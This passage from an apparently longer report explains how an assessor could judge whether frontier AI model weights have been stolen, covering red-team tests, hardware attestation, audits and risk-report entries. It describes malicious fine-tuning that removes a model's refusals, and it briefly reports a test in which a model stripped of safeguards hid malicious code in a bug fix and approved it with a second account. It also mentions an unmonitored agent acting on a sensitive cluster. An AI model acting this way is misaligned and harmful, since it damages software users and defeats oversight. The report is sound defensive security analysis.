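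An organisation can also pass because the exercise's rules limited the attacking team. According to *AI Security Priorities*, organisations often give the team too few resources, restrict what it may try or don't ensure that anyone fixes what it finds. An exercise in which the team may not contact employees or touch the research cluster provides little evidence that the weights are safe from a thief who can do both. The assessor needs to know what was off limits, how long the team had and whether the defenders knew about the exercise in advance.

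The attacker a test imitates matters as much as the test's rules. According to the agenda, commercial teams can generally imitate persistent criminal groups and some leading state institutions, but none can fully imitate the most capable states. Ten testers working for three months put in two and a half person-years, a tiny fraction of the effort in the top-priority state operation RAND describes.

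The same exercise can therefore be good evidence about one attacker and poor evidence about another. Suppose the testers lack a top state's skills, so weights that the state could steal would still pass 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 95/90, and a pass raises a 40% estimate of security only to 41%.

A head start can make up for some of the difference. The agenda suggests giving the team an employee's login, the network access it would get by exploiting an unknown software flaw, entry to the building and full knowledge of the system. The testers then skip the steps a state would pay heavily to complete. If they still can't copy the weights, the remaining defences must be fairly strong.

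If the team reaches the weights, the developer can fix the flaw and ask the team to try again. The agenda proposes deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four for other serious ones, followed by another test. Passing that test is evidence that the weights are secure from then on, but the earlier failure shows that somebody could have taken them in the months before the repair.

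Some of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells these exercises. They disclose this, and RAND had the paper reviewed by people with no financial interest in its recommendations. The claim that commercial teams can't fully imitate top states is also more credible because it limits what Irregular can promise.

### Tests by government agencies

Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies know more than commercial testers about how foreign states break into networks, and some break into networks themselves. *AI Security Priorities* argues that exercises led by such agencies could be better than commercial ones because the agencies can draw on real intelligence. CISA's test break-ins at other organisations suggest that government testers can be hard to detect.

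If a company's defenses held against a government team with long access and few restrictions, that would be the best available evidence that a top state couldn't steal the weights. The result could still be wrong, because the government agency has to protect its own secrets and may not use its best tools on a company's network. It might also base its attacks on methods it has seen and miss one that a rival uses.

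The developer and the public would also need to trust the agency. It might keep a flaw secret to use in its own operations, and a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed might hesitate to announce that one had failed. An outside reviewer could check that the agency had reported all its findings to the developer.

The agenda describes these tests as projects for governments and companies to develop, not as a service developers can already use. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release. But those tests mostly examine what a model can do, so an assessor shouldn't treat government testing alone as evidence that a model's weights are secure.

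The agenda also suggests a more permanent arrangement, modeled on inspections of nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors full time at each operating reactor site. Inspectors who worked at an AI developer all year would see changes that a visiting team would miss, though they might grow friendly with the people they inspect.

### Proof from hardware

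Encryption protects stored weights, but an intruder who controls an ordinary server may be able to copy them while the model runs. Confidential computing, which major cloud companies and chipmakers offer, reduces this risk by running the model in a part of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read.

The chip can also prove to an outsider what it is running, in a process called remote attestation:

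1. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software in the protected area.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. A separate server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs.
4. If they match, the server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

Someone who copies the encrypted file to another computer can't use it, because the server won't release the key to that computer. If the system works, even the cloud company's administrators can't read the weights. An inspector could check which machines receive the key instead of judging what the hosts' staff are likely to do, which could help settle the dispute over whether Anthropic's cloud hosts can take its weights.

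Attestation proves only that a particular chip was running particular software when it signed the attestation. The approved software may have a flaw that lets data out. The developer may also hold an unencrypted copy of the weights elsewhere, most likely where it trained the model. According to *AI Security Priorities*, current efforts focus on running finished models, while training systems hold equally sensitive material. An auditor would have to find every copy before the proof could cover them all.

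The proof also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that would prove their location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world. Anyone who extracted such a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. *AI Security Priorities* adds that even the most advanced protected systems depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. Chipmakers also lack a common format for the proofs, which makes the proofs harder for outsiders to check.

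The agenda proposes a stronger device, a *secure weight module*. It would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant case, with no operating system and only a few permitted commands. No command would release the weights, so an intruder who controlled all the surrounding computers still couldn't copy them. Because the device would be much simpler than an ordinary AI chip, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its main protections work. Outsiders could confirm that a module was genuine before anyone loaded weights into it.

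Nobody has built the complete module, and the agenda expects it to take several years. The missing parts include:

- a chip that can run large models but nothing else
- a case that resists physical attack by a state, which leading firms estimate would take 18 months to four years to develop
- a way to answer users without gradually revealing the weights
- a system for managing keys and updates across many modules.

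A finished module would strongly support a claim about the copies of the weights inside it. It wouldn't show that nobody had copied the weights before the developer loaded them, and it wouldn't stop someone from training another model to imitate the original model's answers.

### Intelligence about a rival's copy

An intelligence agency might learn that a rival has taken the weights, for example from a source inside a foreign laboratory or an intercepted message. Such evidence does not depend on the developer's defences, so it could reveal a theft that left no trace in the logs.

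A credible report that a rival holds the weights would nearly settle the matter, and the assessor should treat them as exposed even if the developer had done well in other tests. The report could still be mistaken. For example, a foreign model may closely resemble an American one because its developer trained it on the American model's answers. The assessor should ask whether the report is based on evidence of the weights themselves, such as a matching file.

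Hearing nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival state holds a copy. If it does, the agency has a 25% chance of finding out, and then a 50% chance of telling the assessor. The assessor would therefore have only a 12.5% chance of hearing about a copy that exists, so hearing nothing lowers the estimate only from 20% to 18%. An agency may also keep quiet to protect its source, and the assessor can't tell whether it is doing that or has found nothing.

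*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, urges American agencies to look for foreign efforts against AI developers and share what they find through classified and unclassified channels. It suggests following an existing programme that gives critical infrastructure operators classified threat briefings. Its author also worries that foreign hackers could end up knowing more about unreleased American models than American officials do. Agencies are unlikely to look for a stolen copy of a model they don't know exists.

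The article argues for collecting this intelligence but doesn't report any about stolen weights. A warning that a state is targeting a developer wouldn't show that the state had succeeded, but it should raise the assessor's estimate of how likely an attempt is, which makes strong defences more important.

### Checking security without helping attackers

An assessor rarely needs the details of a defence that would help an attacker defeat it. The assessor would benefit from knowing, for example, that a team of 12 with an employee's login spent ten weeks trying to copy the weights from any of four sites and failed. An attacker would learn little from this.

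Brundage and colleagues propose that the developer's board and senior executives, and sometimes regulators, receive the full audit report. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Readers then wouldn't have to trust the developer's choice of what to leave out, though they would still have to trust that the auditor is competent and independent, and that the developer let it see everything relevant.

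*AI Security Priorities* suggests using reviewers with security clearances for the most sensitive evidence. Before granting a clearance, a government checks the person's finances, foreign contacts and background, which makes it less likely that a reviewer is working for a spy agency. A clearance doesn't show that the reviewer understands AI infrastructure or will stand up to the developer. The public also has to trust the government that grants the clearance, which may be a problem for assessors in other countries.

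To limit the damage an untrustworthy colleague could do, auditors can work on the developer's premises, use computers that the developer monitors, and divide the evidence so that nobody sees all of it. But a weakness may become visible only when someone puts the pieces together, so at least one lead auditor still has to understand how they fit.

Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for this trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. For example, it might prove that every machine on a list ran approved software without publishing the software. Readers would still have to trust that the list was complete. The methods also need to become much more efficient before developers can use them on large systems.

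Some developers may refuse to show anyone a piece of evidence. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. A presumption of compromise has the same effect. A developer with a good reason to withhold a document can usually support its claim by other means, such as letting a vetted team attack the system the document describes.

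### What frontier developers have published

Frontier developers have published little outside evidence about the security of their weights. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that some leading developers hired conventional security auditors, for example for SOC 2, but that outside assessment of how well developers protected model weights was far less developed. They concluded that no mechanism existed to confirm with confidence that AI companies' safety and security claims were accurate.

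The most thorough outside reviews they describe, such as METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, concern risks other than weight theft. Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, but OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download, so they did not need protection from theft.

In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still found that regulators and companies lacked practical ways to verify whether an organisation met AI security standards. It also noted that developers had no reliable way to show outsiders that they could withstand attacks by the most capable states. Some developers may have private test results, and others may have published more since these two papers appeared. An assessor should therefore ask each developer for its most recent outside test of weight security, including which attacker the testers imitated and which copies of the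 weights they tried to reach.

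## Recording the result in a risk assessment

A regulator may rely on an assessor's conclusion a year later, and the developer may want to dispute it. A sentence such as "We consider the weights adequately protected" helps neither, because no later event could prove it wrong.

### What an entry contains

A usable entry has five parts.

| Part | What the assessor writes | What goes wrong without it |
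|---|---|---|
| Security claim | Which weights, in which places, over which period, against which attacker | Readers apply the finding to copies or attackers that nobody examined |
| Default | Which presumption applies, and the threshold for overturning it | Readers can't tell a finding from an assumption |
| Evidence | Each piece of evidence, who checked it, and how far it moved the estimate | Critics can dispute only the conclusion |
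| Date | The last day the evidence covers, and the day the entry expires | An old finding passes for a current one |
| Reversal | The events or evidence that would change the result | The developer doesn't know what to produce, and nobody knows when to look again |

Some published assessments already do part of this. Anthropic (2025) dated its pilot report on sabotage by its own models to early summer 2025 and relied mostly on evidence up to 20 August, so readers can tell that an event in September probably didn't affect the conclusion.

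METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) includes an appendix on how it differs from the original review of Anthropic's evidence on automated research, which METR kept online. An assessor of weight security could likewise keep old entries available and note what changed and why.

The assessor can record one of three results. "Exposed" is a finding of fact and needs positive evidence, such as a file on a download site that matches the developer's own. Otherwise, the result is "presumption lifted" if the evidence brought the probability of exposure below the threshold, and "presumed exposed" if it didn't. "Presumption lifted" is a weaker claim than "secure", because an assessor who lifts the presumption whenever the estimate is just under 10% will be wrong almost one time in ten, even if every estimate is accurate.

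Each attacker needs a separate entry, because the same weights can be "presumption lifted" for industrial spies and "presumed exposed" for the strongest states. An assessor who starts from a presumption of protection would write "presumed protected" or "presumption overturned" instead, but each entry would need the same five parts.

### What changes while the presumption stands

While the weights are presumed compromised, the assessor has to consider the developer's customers separately from anyone who might hold a copy. Filters, account bans and monitoring count as safeguards only against the customers.

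*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic makes Fable 5 generally available, with filters that block more requests, and restricts Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, so an assessor who presumes that Fable 5's weights are compromised has to judge it by Mythos 5's test results.

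Presuming compromise also invalidates some of the arguments in a typical risk report. In February, Anthropic reasoned that a non-expert who wanted to make a biological weapon would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It had earlier predicted that effective, publicly known jailbreaks would generally be available on no more than one day in five to ten, because it would find and fix them. The days without a jailbreak would interrupt a customer's project, but not the project of someone with a stolen copy, because the developer can't patch that copy.

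In the same analysis, Anthropic did consider an attacker who steals the weights for private use and another who makes an unguarded version widely available. It thought the first unlikely because theft would be very hard for most attackers. It gave the same reason for the second and added that the thief would have to spread the model without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. Under a presumption of compromise, the difficulty of theft no longer counts, which leaves only the possibility that Anthropic would stop the spread. But a developer that gets a file removed from one website can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

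Other findings hold whether or not anyone has obtained the weights. Anthropic wrote that its less capable ASL-2 models contribute little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to dangerous users. The assessor can keep that judgement unchanged because it already assumes those users have full access.

The entry also has to stay open after the developer withdraws the model from sale, until the model is too outdated to matter.

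The assessor should record two figures, because presuming a theft doesn't make it certain. The first is the chance of a catastrophe if someone holds a copy of the weights, which is the situation the precautions have to address. The second is that chance multiplied by the probability of exposure, and only this figure belongs in the model's total risk.

### Testing what a thief could do

A model that refuses dangerous requests can look harmless in a test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20%. After OpenAI's researchers trained the model not to refuse and gave it more training in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

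The researchers did this to find out what an attacker could make of the model before OpenAI released it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. It had three parts:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability.
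2. They trained one version on biology problems while it could browse the web. Some of the problems were laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find.
3. They trained another version on 264 practice hacking challenges, with a command line and standard hacking tools.

They then compared the results with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in making known biological weapons.

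The biology version scored one point above o3 on one of four internal tests and below it on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. The hacking version improved little and stayed below o3 on every test. None of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model hadn't reached High in either field.

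An assessor can use the same method for weights that are presumed exposed, but has to adapt it to the attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't train such a model from scratch. That description reasonably fits a well-funded criminal group. A state could spend far more, while an amateur might only download a leaked copy from which someone else has removed the refusals.

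The method can also underestimate what a thief could do with the weights. The researchers acknowledged that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and they didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They estimated that the hacking version would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges. A developer might notice a customer making hundreds of attempts at the same problem, but wouldn't see a thief doing so on a private copy.

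OpenAI went ahead with the release, partly because of these results. The results provide little evidence about the models of 2026, and the researchers warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that OpenAI has since trained a version of GPT-5.4 to be better at cybersecurity and less restricted, for use by vetted defenders.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one challenge 122 times with several models. It had removed Mythos 5's normal safeguards and allowed internet access. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, ten of the runs led to unsupervised action against real targets. In the most serious case, the model hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to approve it.

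Anthropic took a similar approach in an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4, in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The ratio of 2.53 was just below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stricter safeguards. All the plans still contained critical failures. Anthropic didn't repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, the model a thief would most have wanted, so its February report has no such figure for that model.

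The accounts of the British test and Anthropic's trial describe models without safeguards but don't mention further training for harm. An assessor should therefore treat the test results as a minimum for what a capable thief could do.

Usually only the developer can run these tests on a closed model, so the assessor has to ask for them. Each test also creates another dangerous set of weights. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss private. A developer that tests a closed model this way should add the new version to its inventory and protect it at least as well as the original.

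### Marginal and absolute risk

If the tests show that a stolen copy would be dangerous, but rival companies have equally capable models, whether the theft matters depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic assesses both marginal risk, which is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, which is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. According to thezvi, the aim is to be candid about absolute risk even when the marginal risk is small.

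The marginal risk of a theft depends on what the thief could use instead. An open-weight model of the same ability is a good substitute for a stolen copy, but a rival's closed model is a poor one because it still has filters. According to the blog on Anthropic's August report, which gives no measurements, the open model GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, a theft of Mythos 5 would add little marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They hadn't given the other models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so the true difference may have been even smaller.

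Absolute risk counts the stolen copy in full, along with the copies thieves could take from other developers with similar security. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, a criminal group needs only one of them, and it has an independent 10% chance of holding each. The chance that it holds at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A given developer's model makes the difference only if the group holds it and none of the other four, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6%.

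If security gets worse everywhere and each chance rises to 50%, the group almost certainly has a model (97%). But each developer's marginal contribution falls to 3.1%, so all five could truthfully report that their marginal risk had halved.

An assessor should therefore record both the marginal and the absolute figure. The marginal figure helps a developer decide whether acting alone would achieve anything, while a regulator who can set rules for all five needs the absolute figure. Wallace and colleagues make the related point that a series of open model releases could bring the field to High or Critical without any single release adding much.

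### What a lifted presumption covers

Lifting the presumption clears one set of weights, and only for the copies, hosts and period that the evidence covered. Anthropic's February inventory shows why the assessor needs a precise list. It groups models into categories, with a single row for internal models. It also includes Claude Gov, a version for national security work that runs on Amazon's networks for secret and top-secret material. Anthropic separately assessed a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. Evidence about the public Opus 4.6 wouldn't clear the internal models, Claude Gov or the version with reduced refusals.

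The period has to start when the weights first existed, because later security improvements can't undo an earlier theft and mainly help the next model. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it expected that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". An assessor would have to ask how well the controls worked in those first months, and what protected the weights before the launch.

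Even if nothing goes wrong, an entry should expire, because attackers can keep trying. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that developers publish risk reports at least every six months, which would be a natural limit for an entry too. But that may be too long for a claim that depends on attackers' skills. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months. At that rate, they would nearly triple in six months.

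### What brings the presumption back

Some events should restore the presumption before the entry expires.

| Event | Why the old evidence no longer suffices | What could lift the presumption again |
|---|---|---|
| The developer puts a copy on a new host | Nobody has tested the weights there | An audit or attack exercise that includes the host |
| Logs have an unexplained gap | A theft in that time might have left no trace | Separate records of the same days, such as the host's traffic data |
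| Attackers' abilities jump | Earlier testers imitated a weaker attacker | A new exercise with the new tools |
| A control turns out not to have worked | The earlier estimate gave the developer credit for it | A search of the period when it was off |

A plausible explanation doesn't make up for missing logs. Anthropic believed that the unmonitored agent on its sensitive cluster had meant to delete only its own jobs, but it couldn't confirm this because it had no record of what the agent did. If the same cluster held model weights, an assessor would need some other record to rule out that they had been copied.

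A jump in attackers' abilities is harder to date. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A developer that repairs urgent flaws within two weeks would have finished before most attackers could exploit them in 2022, but not in 2026. An earlier clearance that relied on that repair time should lapse.

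A jump in attackers' capabilities changes the risk of theft only from that point on. Suppose the probability that the weights had already been stolen was 6% in June, and new tools then give attackers a 5% chance of stealing them by December. The total probability is 1 − 0.94 × 0.95, or 10.7%, which is enough to restore the presumption of compromise if the threshold is 10%.

The assessor should restore the presumption first and investigate afterwards. Anthropic did something similar with its rating for misalignment, the risk that its models act against their developers' intentions. It raised the rating from "very low" to "low" mainly because of the British test, before it had seen the transcripts, even though it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

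### A case from start to finish

In a new invented case, a developer finished training a model on 1 March 2026. It keeps one copy of the weights on its own cluster and another on a rented one. An assessor wants to know by the end of August whether industrial spies have the weights. The threshold for presuming compromise is 10%, because a missed exposure would be nine times as bad as a needless presumption.

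Before looking at the evidence, the assessor thinks there is a 40% chance that these spies couldn't steal the weights, a 40% chance that they could but haven't, and a 20% chance that they already have. Out of 1,000 such models, 400, 400 and 200 would fall into the three groups.

The developer has detected no theft, but it would have noticed only 30% of thefts, so the share stolen falls just to 14.9%. In August, an independent team tries to reach the weights at both sites and fails. The assessor thinks the team would fail 95% of the time against weights that spies couldn't steal, and 40% of the time against weights that they could.

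| Models remaining | Not stealable | Stealable, not stolen | Stolen | Share stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 400 | 200 | 20% |
| After no alarm | 400 | 400 | 140 | 14.9% |
| After the failed attack | 380 | 160 | 56 | 9.4% |

The result is just under the threshold, so the assessor can lift the presumption. But the team didn't look for signs of a theft. Its failure to steal the weights lowers the estimate only by making it less likely that they could ever have been stolen. This assumes that the developer hasn't changed its controls since it made the weights. If the developer had rebuilt its access system in July, the August exercise would have tested different defences, and the estimate would have stayed at 14.9%.

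The decision also depends on the assumption that the team would fail 40% of the time against stealable weights. If it would fail 50% of the time, the last row becomes 380, 200 and 70, the share stolen is 10.8%, and the presumption stands. The result changes at a failure rate of about 44%. The presumption would also stand if the failure rate were 40% but the chance of noticing a theft were 20% instead of 30%, because the share stolen would then be 10.6%.

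An assessor who can't choose between 40% and 50% has to use the default and record the weights as presumed exposed. The developer could then pay for a second exercise by a team that works independently. If that team also failed, the estimate would fall to 5.0% on the first assumption and 7.1% on the second, and the choice would no longer matter.

In this case, suppose the team has a record that supports the lower figure: it got into 60% of comparable systems that had known weaknesses. The assessor then writes:

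- Result: presumption lifted for industrial spies. The assessor has made no finding about states.
- Security claim: both copies of the model's weights, on the developer's cluster and the rented one, withstood industrial spies from 1 March to 31 August 2026.
- Default: presumption of compromise, with a threshold of 10%.
- Evidence: no alarm, with a 30% chance of noticing a theft (20% to 14.9%); one failed attack by an independent team at both sites (14.9% to 9.4%); change records, which the assessor checked, showing the same controls throughout.
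- Date: evidence to 31 August 2026; the entry expires on 28 February 2027.
- Reversal: a copy on a third host, an unexplained gap in either site's logs, a jump in spies' abilities, a change to the controls before the August exercise that the records missed, or evidence that the team fails against more than 44% of stealable systems.
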